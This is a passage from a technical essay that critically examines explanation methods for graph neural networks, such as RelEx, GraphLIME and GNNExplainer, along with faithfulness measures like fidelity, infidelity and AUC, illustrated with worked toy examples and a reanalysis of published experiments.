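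RelEx needs a model that accepts altered graphs. A bank's fraud detection service might score an account from its own records and not let users remove a payment to see how the score changes. Services may also charge for queries or limit them, and explaining every paper in Cora with 1,000 samples each takes 2.7 million queries. If a service returns only a label, the surrogate has less to learn from, because a drop in confidence from 99% to 51% leaves the label unchanged.

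RelEx also assumes that the model's outputs on altered graphs are meaningful. A GNN trained on whole molecules has no training examples of a carbon atom with most of its bonds missing, so its output there may depend on quirks of how it extrapolates. Suppose a citation model predicts the class Neural Networks for any paper without links, whatever its words. The ideal mask is then empty for every paper the model puts in that class. The empty mask correctly shows that the prediction needs no links, but it reflects the model's default rather than what the citations contributed. Many methods for testing explanations have the same problem.

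Zhang and colleagues chose breadth-first sampling partly because they assumed that closer nodes have more influence on the prediction. That is often reasonable, but it fails for paper A in the toy network, because A's label after two rounds depends on the distant node D.

RelEx keeps node features fixed, so it measures the effect of a link given the words of the paper at the other end. If a paper's own words determine the topic the model predicts, every sample gets the same prediction and the best mask is empty. This correctly shows that the links didn't affect the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the model chose that topic.

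### Enough for the prediction, but not what the model used

Suppose a model outputs 1 for a paper if at least one of its neighbours contains "reward", and the target paper has three such neighbours. Any one of the three links is enough to preserve the output, so the ideal mask contains only one. That link is at best a partial explanation of the prediction, because the model treats all three identically and would still output 1 if the reported link were deleted.

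Kosan and colleagues found this pattern in the explainers they tested, which did not include RelEx. Removing an explanation from the graph seldom changed the prediction, though it did so more often as they removed more edges. They also retrained GNNs on the graphs left after removing the explanations, and the retrained GNNs often predicted about as well as the originals. The retraining result is stronger evidence of redundancy in the data than of how any one trained model behaves, but a sufficient set of edges is least informative when the data is redundant.

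*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports that GNNs designed to explain themselves can even produce explanations that are "unambiguously unrelated" to how they infer labels. RelEx explains a model from outside, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But if a built-in explanation can be irrelevant to the model's reasoning, a mask found by imitating the model deserves at least as much suspicion.

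### Different runs, different edges

If RelEx explains the same prediction twice, it draws different samples, trains a surrogate from different starting weights and starts the mask search from a different point. The Gumbel version also adds random noise at every step. Any of these can change the reported edges.

GNNExplainer's explanations vary considerably between runs, even though it uses no samples or surrogate. Kosan and colleagues ran it three times on the same GNN and compared the ten highest-scoring edges. They measured overlap as the number of edges in both explanations divided by the number in either. On IMDB-B, a dataset of collaborations between actors, the overlap was 0.18 to 0.19, or about three shared edges out of ten. On AIDS, a set of molecules, it was 0.80, or about nine out of ten. However, the average AIDS graph has only 16 edges, so two random sets of ten would share about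 six.

*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) attributes such differences to the explainer's random starting point. Over five runs of GNNExplainer, the distance between the sets of top six edges averaged 4.39, where zero would mean identical sets. The paper reduces the variation by aligning the model's internal representations of the explanation and of the full graph, but a RelEx user has no access to those representations.

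Repeating the whole RelEx procedure, including the sampling, shows how stable an explanation is, but two or three repeats give only a rough idea. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) reran its own method with several random seeds and cautions that a standard deviation from three seeds indicates no more than an order of magnitude.

Combining the repeats is harder. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) traces the inconsistency in GNNs with built-in explanations to redundant edges that remain when the size penalty is weak, and proposes combining several explanations. Averaging should remove edges that appear only by accident, but it works badly when edges can replace one another. If each run picks one of the three "reward" neighbours at random, each edge averages about 0.33, and a threshold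 of 0.5 removes all three.

RelEx's option to learn several masks seems to address this, since it could report each "reward" link in turn. Kosan and colleagues support the general idea. They found that the quality of GNNExplainer's explanations stayed stable while the edges changed, and concluded that several explanations of similar quality exist and that no single one is complete. Several masks are useful if each preserves the model's prediction, because they then show that more than one part of the graph is sufficient for that prediction.

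But RelEx produces as many masks as the user asks for, whether or not the prediction has that many reasons. In the earlier example of a paper whose own words determine its topic, the first mask might give every link a value of 0.01. The reward for differing from that mask, with a weight of 0.1, then lowers the objective by 0.45 for each link that the second mask raises to 0.99, while a size penalty of 0.1 per link raises it by only about 0.10. The second explanation therefore includes every link in the neighbourhood, although none of them affects the prediction.

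Zhang and colleagues show a milder case, in which both masks for a molecule include the same hexagonal ring but the first also includes edges that they call noise. The cleaner second mask is a benefit of diversity, as they say, but a user who had asked for one explanation would have received the noisy one. Querying the model on each mask, with and without its doubtful edges, would distinguish real alternatives from artifacts of the search.

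### Is the surrogate worth having?

The objection that RelEx's surrogate is unnecessary is strongest when the user can access the model's gradients. *Database Views as Explanations for Relational Deep Learning* (Rissaki, Fountalis and colleagues, 2026) compared masks learned through the model itself with heuristics that treat the model as a black box. The learned masks were more efficient to compute and gave better explanations in most cases.

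The disagreement is partly about how to classify GNNExplainer. It needs gradients, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (2024) credits RelEx with removing that restriction. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, however, lists GNNExplainer among the methods that need only inputs and outputs. If that were correct, RelEx's extra step would be unnecessary.

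That doesn't prove that a black-box explainer needs a surrogate, because a user can also search for explanations using only queries to the model. The survey mentions policy gradients, which can learn a mask from the model's outputs by drawing random masks, running the model on each, and making the edges in the successful masks more likely. Zhang and colleagues tried another direct search, adapted from an earlier method called Anchors. It did worse than RelEx on their rule-based model, but one adapted algorithm is weak evidence against the whole approach.

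The result depends heavily on how the search is done. Suppose paper U has 18 more links that the model ignores. A greedy search that starts with no links has no guidance at first, because neither of the two important links has any effect alone. If it breaks ties at random, it adds six irrelevant links on average before it adds an important one. It works much better to start from the full graph, delete each link in turn, and restore it if the prediction changes. After 20 queries, only the two important links remain. Because this search checks every deletion on the real model, the links it keeps always preserve the prediction.

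When links can replace one another, the result of this simple search depends on the order in which it deletes them, and it may miss a smaller set that a different order would have found. But for a single explanation of one prediction, a thousand samples and a surrogate seem to add little.

RelEx has a clearer advantage when queries are slow or arrive in batches, because it can choose all its samples in advance and submit them together. A step-by-step search has to wait for each answer before it picks the next graph.

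## How can one measure whether an explanation is faithful?

One needs a separate test to check whether an explanation from GraphLIME or RelEx matches the model. Most tests alter the input according to the explanation, run the model again and compare the outputs. The main alternative is to compare the explanation with a known correct one.

The choice of test matters even for a simple model. Suppose a model outputs 1 for a paper if the graph contains at least one of two edges, a and b, and 0 otherwise. The graph contains both, so the model outputs 1. An explainer could report a, b, both or neither.

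### Keeping the explanation, or removing it

The keep-only test runs the model on the explanation alone, and the remove test runs it on everything else. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, score the two tests over $N$ explained nodes as

$$\mathrm{Fid}_- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{keep}} = \hat{y}_i\right], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{remove}} = \hat{y}_i\right]$$

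where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction on the full graph. Each score is the share of predictions that change. $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ should be close to 0, which means that the explanations are sufficient for the predictions. $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ should be close to 1, which means that they are necessary. Other papers use the drop in the predicted class's probability instead of the share of changed labels.

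In the two-edge model, the explanation "a" gets a perfect $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ of 0, because a alone preserves the output. It also gets the worst possible $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ of 0, because the output stays at 1 when a is removed. The explanation "a and b" passes both tests.

Amara and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. With equal weights it is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Fid}_+\,(1-\mathrm{Fid}_-)}{\mathrm{Fid}_+ + (1-\mathrm{Fid}_-)}$$

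This gives 0 for "a" and 1 for "a and b". A score of 0 seems harsh for a user who wanted one adequate reason for the prediction, and Amara and colleagues suggest that such users look at the two scores separately. The remove test is the more independent check for RelEx, because RelEx already searches for sufficient edges.

### Infidelity

Some explainers give each edge a score instead of choosing a set. Wang and colleagues judge such scores by a measure from Yeh and colleagues, usually called infidelity. It treats the scores as predictions of how far the output will fall when edges disappear:

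$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\left(\Phi^\top \epsilon - \left(f(x) - f(x-\epsilon)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the list of scores and $\epsilon$ represents a random deletion, with a 1 for each deleted edge. The product $\Phi^\top\epsilon$ is the sum of the deleted edges' scores, and $f(x) - f(x-\epsilon)$ is the fall in the output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

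If the three possible deletions in the two-edge model are equally likely, the results are as follows:

| Deleted edges | Actual fall | Scores (0.5, 0.5) | Scores (1, 0) | Scores (0, 0) | Scores (1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| **Infidelity** | | **1/6** | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/9** |

Sharing the credit halves the infidelity compared with giving it all to a. The scores (1, 0) do no better than (0, 0), which treats both edges as irrelevant. The best possible scores have a formula,

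$$\Phi^* = \left(\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\epsilon^\top]\right)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon\left(f(x)-f(x-\epsilon)\right)\right]$$

which gives (1/3, 1/3) here. Their infidelity is still 1/9, because no sum of separate scores can reproduce an either-or rule.

The ranking also depends on which deletions are likely. If each edge disappears independently with probability 0.1, infidelity is 0.045 for (0.5, 0.5), 0.09 for (1, 0) and 0.01 for (0, 0). The scores (0, 0), which give neither edge any importance, now rank best because the two edges rarely disappear together.

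Wang and colleagues extend the measure to subgraphs by replacing $\Phi^\top\epsilon$ with the drop that a deletion causes in the model's output when the model is given only the explanation. If all deletions are equally likely, the subgraph "a" then has an infidelity of 1/3, and the whole graph has an infidelity of 0.

### Small changes to a node

*Probing GNN Explainers* tests whether an explanation still works when the node changes slightly. It makes a set $\mathcal{K}$ containing node $u$ and altered copies of it, with small changes to the node's features or a few of its edges rewired. The unfaithfulness of an explanation $E_u$ is

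$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{u' \in \mathcal{K}} \left\lVert f(G_{u'}) - f\left(t(E_u, G_{u'})\right) \right\rVert_2$$

where $G_{u'}$ is the computation graph of a copy and $t$ sets to zero whatever the explanation leaves out. A faithful explanation scores close to 0.

Suppose $\mathcal{K}$ contains the original paper in the two-edge model and two copies, each with one of the edges rewired to a paper that the model ignores. The model outputs 1 for all three. With the explanation "a", it still outputs 1 for the original and for the copy without b, but 0 for the copy without a. The unfaithfulness is 1/3 for "a" and 0 for "a and b".

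This measure can miss GraphLIME's errors because $t$ masks features only on the target node, not on its neighbours. In the earlier example, paper P's output depended on whether its neighbours contained "neuron". Erasing P's own words never changes that output, so every list of words gets a perfect score of 0, including GraphLIME's wrong answer, "table".

### Fixing the chosen features and randomising the rest

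Deleting a feature is less straightforward than deleting an edge. In Cora, setting a word to zero doesn't remove information but asserts that the paper lacks the word. *BAGEL* (2022) gives the impossibility of fully removing a feature as the reason for RDT-Fidelity, a measure that *Zorro* (2021) introduced. RDT stands for rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. The measure fixes the features in the explanation, replaces the others with random values $Z$, and records how often the prediction stays the same:

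$$\mathbb{E}_{Z}\left[\mathbb{1}\left[f(X) = f\left(X \odot M + Z \odot (1 - M)\right)\right]\right]$$

The mask $M$ has a 1 for every feature to fix. Higher is better, and 1 is perfect.

The same calculation works for edges. If each unfixed edge has a 50% chance of being in the graph, fixing edge a in the two-edge model gives a perfect score of 1. Fixing nothing gives 0.75, because at least one edge is in the graph three times out of four.

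Such a number can be misleading, as the example of paper P, which has three neighbours, shows. Fixing "neuron" everywhere gives a score of 1. Fixing the irrelevant word "table" and switching "neuron" on or off at random gives 7/8, or 87.5%, which is high but no better than the score of an empty explanation.

The random values also have to be realistic. If each Cora word had a 50% chance of appearing, a randomised paper would contain about 700 words instead of 18.

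### Agreement with a planted pattern

When researchers plant a pattern, or motif, in a graph, they can check whether the explainer finds it. The usual score is AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $E^+$ is the set of edges in the motif, $E^-$ the set of other edges and $s_e$ the explainer's score for edge $e$, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|E^+||E^-|} \sum_{e \in E^+} \sum_{e' \in E^-} \left( \mathbb{1}[s_e > s_{e'}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_e = s_{e'}] \right)$$

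The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random motif edge has a higher score than a random edge outside the motif, counting ties as half. Random scores average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

This formula does not include the model $f$, so AUC measures faithfulness only if the model relies on the motif. *Probing GNN Explainers* recounts a 2021 warning by Faber and colleagues that the model may not rely on it. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a weak model may have learned an entirely different rationale.

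When the ground truth is the popular house-shaped motif, a square with a triangular roof, it may include edges the model ignores. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone also led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. Suppose a model uses only the square, which has four of the house's six edges, and the computation graph has 14 other edges. Scored against the whole house, an explainer that correctly gives the square's edges 1 and all others 0 gets an AUC of 0.83, while one that highlights all six edges gets 1, even though the model ignores two of them.

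The paper addresses this by searching for the smallest motif that determines a particular GNN's predictions and comparing explanations with that motif. This is sound, but finding the motif already amounts to explaining the model, and it has to be done before the explainer can be tested.

Planted patterns can still be informative. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanations by how often they were sufficient and how often they were necessary, much as in the keep-only and remove tests. On three datasets with known patterns, these scores correlated strongly with how well the explanations matched the patterns. One would expect this if the models had mostly learned the intended patterns, but it doesn't guarantee that another model will learn them.

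### Masked graphs that resemble nothing in training

Tests that run the model don't require a known correct explanation, but they run the model on inputs unlike the graphs it was trained on. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the known reason for a molecule's mutagenicity is often an NO₂ group. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that this explanation has only two edges, far fewer than any whole molecule. If the prediction changes when the model is given only those two edges, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may be unable to handle such a small graph.

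Soft masks also create strange inputs. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) took a graph that a GNN classified correctly and weighted the motif's edges 0.9 and all other edges 0.3. The GNN then misclassified the graph, even though the weights emphasised exactly the right edges.

Zheng and colleagues' correction is to make smaller changes. Instead of removing the whole explanation, their remove test deletes each of its edges with probability $\alpha_1$. Their keep-only test keeps the explanation and also keeps each other edge with probability $\alpha_2$. With $P(\cdot)$ for the probability of the class, $S$ for the explanation and $R_\alpha$ for a random selection that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$, the corrected scores are

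$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(G) - P\left(G - R_{\alpha_1}(S)\right)\right], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(G) - P\left(S + R_{\alpha_2}(G - S)\right)\right]$$

They used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so the model sees graphs that are nearly complete.

To test the correction, Zheng and colleagues damaged the planted motifs by known amounts and checked whether the scores got worse as the damage grew. A perfect remove test would have a rank correlation of −1 with the damage. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the original $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ had a positive correlation in four, meaning that it tended to give more damaged explanations higher scores. The corrected version reached −0.99 or better in seven. In the eighth it was +1, a fully reversed ranking, which they attribute to that model's poor generalisation on the task. These results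 are impressive, but they use closeness to the planted motif as the gold standard, so they have the same problem as that standard.

Small changes also make redundant edges hard to detect. For "a and b" in the two-edge model, the original $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is 1, but the corrected one is only 0.01 because both edges must be removed together. With 50 random draws, the number Zheng and colleagues used, there is a 61% chance that this never happens and the measured score is 0, the same as for "a" alone.

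In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues tested the measures on explanations they knew to be unfaithful. In one of their datasets, the label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. They trained GNNs with built-in explanations to classify these graphs almost perfectly while reporting only the green or the violet node as the reason. A good measure should reject all of these explanations. For one model, the original keep-only test rejected 12%, and Zheng and colleagues' corrected version rejected none, because deleting edges at random reveals nothing about a model that counts nodes.

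Their replacement, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), looks for the worst case among all graphs between the explanation $S$ and the full graph $G$:

$$\mathrm{EST}(S, G) = \max_{S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\left(f(G), f(G')\right)$$

where $d$ is a distance between outputs. In practice it samples a limited number of these graphs. It rejected 48% of the explanations for the same model, and at least 94% in two other datasets.

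EST also rejects the empty explanation for paper A in the two-round toy network. That explanation passes the keep-only test, but deleting only D flips the prediction. EST is deliberately strict and may reject a faithful explanation because one of the intermediate graphs is unlike the training data. It also can't detect irrelevant parts of a sufficient explanation.

Another response is to retrain or adapt the model so that masked graphs are no longer out of distribution. Tai and colleagues found that lightly adapting the classifier reduced drops in fidelity caused by distribution shift rather than by worse explanations. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) goes further by training new GNNs to focus on what an explainer highlights. The explainer's score is the relative gain in performance on data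 unlike the training set. If balanced accuracy on that data rises from 60% to 66%, the explainer scores 10%.

Training a model to concentrate on the features an explainer selects, then testing it on data from other sources, is useful for finding real causes in the data, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. LIME faithfully showed that a classifier relied on the word "Posting", but a model trained to concentrate on that word would do badly on posts from anywhere else. An explainer could therefore get a lower score for being better at exposing a model's reliance on misleading features.

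### Size and chance

An explanation that contains the whole graph passes the keep-only test, the remove test and EST. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their correction doesn't solve this. The effect isn't limited to the extreme case. Suppose the two-edge model's graph has 18 more edges that the model ignores, and someone picks an explanation at random:

| Edges picked at random, out of 20 | Passes keep-only test | Passes remove test |
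|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% |
| 15 | 95% | 55% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

If ten randomly chosen edges preserve the prediction 76% of the time, an explainer whose ten-edge explanations also preserve it 76% of the time is no better than chance. Without this random baseline, 76% might look like a success. The baseline could be even higher on a network as homophilous as Cora, because almost any few neighbours may support the same prediction.

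Fair comparisons need explanations of equal size. Amara and colleagues keep the top $k$ edges from every explainer, and *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) averages $\mathrm{Fid}_+ - \mathrm{Fid}_-$ over several sizes. For soft masks, where it's unclear how many features count as chosen, *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* reports the entropy of the mask alongside its RDT-Fidelity:

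$$H(p) = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is feature $j$'s share of the total weight. Ten equally weighted words have an entropy of 2.3, and all 1,433 of Cora's words together have 7.3.

*Probing GNN Explainers* reports that randomly chosen edges were sometimes at least as faithful as the output of leading methods. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* notes that random nodes or edges can also recover some planted patterns. On the popular synthetic datasets, Amara and colleagues got the best results from simple techniques such as personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by their position in the graph relative to the target and does not use the model.

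*GInX-Eval* adds two more reference points, the planted answer and its inverse, which gives the highest scores to the edges that should matter least. The benchmark in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether highlighted parts of a graph support the prediction better than random ones.

The random baseline shouldn't be too weak, though. In the earlier 14-edge tree, only 5 of the 91 possible pairs of edges form a connected piece that includes the target, as RelEx's samples do. In the other 86, at least one edge is cut off from the target and can't affect it. RelEx could beat random pairs partly because its samples are connected to the target, so a fairer baseline would draw random connected pieces that also include the target.

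### Two ways to remove an edge

A model that averages over neighbours can respond differently to a deleted edge than to one with a weight of zero. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) show in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that this difference also affects the remove test, which can either delete an edge or keep it and block its message.

Suppose a model averages the numbers for "reward" from a paper's three neighbours and predicts Reinforcement Learning if the average is above 1/2. All three numbers are 1, and the explanation consists of two of the links to these neighbours. Deleting those links leaves one neighbour and an average of 1, so the prediction stays the same and $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is 0. If we silence the links instead, the model still divides by three, so the average falls to 1/3, the prediction changes and $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is 1.

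For GNNs that simply add up messages, the two kinds of removal are equivalent. For GNNs that weight neighbours by their number of links or by learned attention, Di Mauro and colleagues compared two edge rankings, one built with each kind of removal. In nine of 11 combinations of model and dataset, each ranking did better under the removal used to build it. They also scored fixed rankings from GNNExplainer under both kinds of removal, and the results differed in seven of the 11 combinations.

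RelEx learns from graphs with edges deleted, while a widely used implementation of GNNExplainer masks messages. A faithfulness test that uses either form of removal could favour one of the two methods, so a paper that compares them should state which form it used.

Measures of faithfulness often disagree. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the context should justify the choice of measure. It gives the example of legal disputes, where ambiguity can let a provider select explanations that are hard to contest. Developers have much the same freedom if they choose the measure after seeing the scores.

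## What did the authors' own experiments show?

The papers that introduced GraphLIME and RelEx don't compare the two methods. Huang and colleagues tested whether GraphLIME's explanations help a user with three tasks. Zhang and colleagues mainly tested whether RelEx recovers a structure they had planted in a graph, and they also measured infidelity.

Huang and colleagues tested GraphLIME with a program instead of human participants. The program followed rules they wrote for how a user would act on an explanation, much as Ribeiro and colleagues had done for LIME. The data were Cora and Pubmed, which has 19,717 papers, 500 word features and three classes. The two models were GraphSAGE, a GNN that combines each node's features with a summary of its neighbours' features, and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They compared GraphLIME with LIME,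 GNNExplainer, a Greedy procedure that removes the most influential features until the prediction changes, and Random, which picks features at random.

### Leaving out added noise

Huang and colleagues added ten random "noisy" features to every paper, trained a GraphSAGE model with a test accuracy above 80%, and explained its predictions for 200 test papers. They counted the noisy features in each explanation. Explanations from GraphLIME and GNNExplainer rarely contained any. LIME's mostly contained one to four, Random's were similar, and Greedy's were slightly better.

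This test favors GraphLIME because HSIC measures dependence, and random noise depends on the output only by coincidence. HSIC Lasso would probably reject the noise just as well if it were run on the papers' true topics, without using the GNN at all. The result shows that GraphLIME filters out noise, which is useful, but not that the words it reports are the ones the model relies on.

Random's result is odd, because Cora has 1,443 features with the noise added, and ten picked at random from all of them would include only 0.07 noisy ones on average. Random may have picked only from the features that aren't zero for the paper in question, which would be about 18 words and the ten noisy features. Ten picked from those would include 3.6 noisy ones on average. If LIME also chose from this small pool, its task was harder than GraphLIME's, because GraphLIME's pool includes the words of the whole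 neighbourhood. Twenty papers can supply up to 360 words, and ten features picked at random from those and the noise would include about 0.3 noisy ones on average. Part of GraphLIME's lead over LIME could therefore come from the size of the pool.

A GNN can memorise some of the noise in its training papers and still classify most other papers correctly. The test also assumes that an accurate model ignores the noise, so a faithful explainer that reported the noisy features would get a worse score. Shuffling these features among the papers and running the GNN again would show whether it uses them.

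### Deciding whether to trust a prediction

For the trust test, Huang and colleagues labelled a random 25% of the features "untrustworthy" and trained a GNN. They then removed those features, ran the model again, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy only if it changed. A simulated user had to work out from the explanations which predictions were trustworthy.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of trusted predictions that deserve trust) and recall (the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusts). With ten features per explanation, the averages over 100 rounds were:

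| Explainer | Cora, GraphSAGE | Pubmed, GraphSAGE | Pubmed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 95.3% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| LIME | 89.3% | 83.6% | 79.1% |
| GNNExplainer | 77.6% | 79.5% | 70.8% |

The correct answers in this test come from the model's own behaviour, unlike those in the noise test, so it comes closest of the three to testing faithfulness. But the simulated user didn't apply the same rule to every explainer.

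For GraphLIME and LIME, the user had a separate linear model that approximated the GNN. The user removed the explanation's untrustworthy features from the linear model's input and mistrusted the prediction only if that model's output changed. For GNNExplainer, Greedy and Random, the user mistrusted the prediction if the explanation contained any untrustworthy feature.

The rule for GNNExplainer is much stricter. The untrustworthy features were a random quarter of the total, and the labels had no effect on the GNN or the explainer. Any list of ten features, however good, therefore avoids all of them with a probability of only about

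$$0.75^{10} \approx 5.6\%$$

Even a perfectly faithful explainer would make this user mistrust 94% of predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues had used the same two rules, explaining that their greedy and random procedures don't show how much each feature contributed. That reason is weaker for GNNExplainer, which gives each feature a weight. It would be fairer to delete the listed untrustworthy features and rerun the GNN itself for every explainer.

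The published scores don't seem to fit the stricter rule either. With 25 features per explanation, the user should mistrust more than 99% of predictions whether the list comes from GNNExplainer or Random, so the two should score almost the same. But on Cora, GNNExplainer scored 76.5% and Random 36.0%. Perhaps GNNExplainer's lists were much shorter than 25 features, or the program applied some other rule. Whatever the reason, GraphLIME's lead over GNNExplainer in this test is not good evidence that its explanations are better.

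GraphLIME beat LIME by 6 to 13 percentage points in a like-for-like comparison. On Cora, the gap was much larger than the reported spreads of 0.5 points for GraphLIME and 1.8 for LIME, and it barely changed with the length of the explanations.

It's harder to tell how good 95.3% is. A user who ignores the explanations and trusts every prediction has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share $T$ of trustworthy predictions, so

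$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{1+T}$$

A user who trusts every prediction would also score 95.3% if 91% of the predictions are trustworthy. That share is plausible on Cora, because removing a quarter of the words at random leaves the GNN with the links and most of the words. Huang and colleagues compared five explainers but did not test this strategy. It would have been a much harder baseline to beat than Random, which scored 40.4% on Cora with ten features.

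GraphLIME uses real neighbours instead of LIME's altered copies, and a nonlinear method instead of a linear one. Fitting an ordinary Lasso to the same neighbours would show which change helped. On Cora, the real neighbours are the more likely cause of the improvement, because the kernel adds little when every feature is zero or one.

### Choosing the better of two models

GraphLIME's last test also used ten added noisy features. Huang and colleagues trained pairs of GraphSAGE models until both had training and test accuracies above 80% and their test accuracies differed by more than five points. They then used Submodular Pick to select 5 to 30 explanations for a simulated user, which counted the noisy features in them and picked the model whose explanations had fewer.

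Over 200 rounds, GraphLIME's users picked the more accurate model more often than users of LIME or GNNExplainer, who did only slightly better than guessing. GraphLIME's users improved as they saw more explanations, then levelled off. The accuracy of guessing over 200 rounds has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a small lead over guessing could be luck.

This test requires more of an explainer than the noise test, because the explanations have to differ between the two models. HSIC Lasso fitted to the true topics would give both models the same lists, so the user would have to guess between them. GNNExplainer may have had a similar problem, since the counts are tied if it reports no noise for either model, as it mostly did in the noise test.

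The test also reverses the noise test's assumption that a model with an accuracy above 80% would ignore the noisy features. Here the less accurate model is expected to rely on them more, even though its accuracy is also above 80%. Ribeiro and colleagues encouraged their classifiers to rely on noisy features by making those features correlate with the classes in the training data but not in the test data. A model is much less likely to learn purely random noise.

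GraphLIME could identify the better model even if neither model used the noisy features. A less accurate model may have more erratic outputs, which depend less clearly on any word. The words' relevance scores then fall, and a noisy feature that scores well by chance is more likely to appear in the explanation. The number of noisy features would still help a user choose a model, but it wouldn't show what the model relies on.

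### RelEx on planted structures

Zhang and colleagues built the TREE-GRID dataset by attaching several grids to a binary tree and adding random, noisy links between them. A three-layer graph convolutional network had to tell from the links alone whether a node belonged to the tree or to a grid. The correct explanation for a node was the structure around it, without the noisy links.

The rivals included a Saliency Map, which scores each edge by the gradient of the model's loss, and Relational Anchors. The latter looks for a set of edges that keeps the predicted class's probability high while the other edges vary. These are the scores on TREE-GRID and two further tasks, a rule-based model and the MUTAG molecules:

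| Explainer | TREE-GRID, AUC | TREE-GRID, infidelity | Rule-based model, AUC | Rule-based model, infidelity | MUTAG, infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency Map | 0.435 | 0.1199 | – | – | 0.05879 |
| Relational Anchors | 0.507 | 0.1110 | 0.522 | 0.0396 | 0.06008 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.567 | 0.0885 | – | – | 0.05557 |
| RelEx, soft mask | 0.547 | 0.0893 | 0.708 | 0.0310 | 0.05659 |
| RelEx, hard mask | 0.587 | 0.0884 | 0.628 | 0.0320 | 0.05573 |

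On TREE-GRID, RelEx with the hard mask had the highest AUC, 0.587, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from random scores. At that AUC, an edge from the planted structure outranked an edge outside it 59% of the time, compared with 57% for GNNExplainer. The preprint gives no error bars for these results. RelEx was also tested in two versions, and the one with the soft mask scored lower than GNNExplainer.

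For a second dataset, TREE-BA, Zhang and colleagues replaced the grids with Barabási–Albert graphs, in which a few nodes have many links and most have few. They report that the hard mask again did best on both measures.

An explainer could beat 0.5 without using the model at all, for instance by ranking edges by their distance from the target. Take a node in the middle of a large grid, with 36 grid edges within three steps. One of its neighbours has a noisy link to a tree node, which has three tree edges of its own. Four edges are therefore outside the grid, one of them two steps out and the rest three steps out. If we score every edge by its closeness to the target, the AUC is

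$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{4 + \frac{12}{2}}{36} + 3 \cdot \frac{16 + \frac{20}{2}}{36}\right) \approx 0.61$$

This is one constructed case, and the average over the dataset could be lower. But it shows that a score of 0.587 needn't reflect anything about the GNN.

The low scores could also result from how the model classifies nodes. A node in the middle of a grid has four neighbours, while one inside a binary tree has three, so a GNN could classify many nodes by counting their links. Most of the grid edges in the answer key would then have little effect on its predictions, and a faithful explainer would leave them out. Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurately their networks classified the nodes, which makes it harder to judge whether the networks had learned the planted structures.

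AUC has a further drawback for explainers that report a small set of edges. If every edge scores either 0 or 1, the AUC is

$$\frac{1 + p - q}{2}$$

where $p$ is the share of the planted edges that the explainer reports and $q$ the share of the other edges. An explainer that reports four of twelve planted edges and makes no mistakes gets only 0.67, even if those four are all the model needs. This may be part of the reason that Relational Anchors scored so close to chance.

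Infidelity is the more relevant measure of faithfulness because it involves the model. The scores for RelEx (0.0884) and GNNExplainer (0.0885) are practically the same. If the model's output is a probability, both scores correspond to a typical error of about 0.30 in predicting how far that probability will fall, compared with 0.35 for the Saliency Map.

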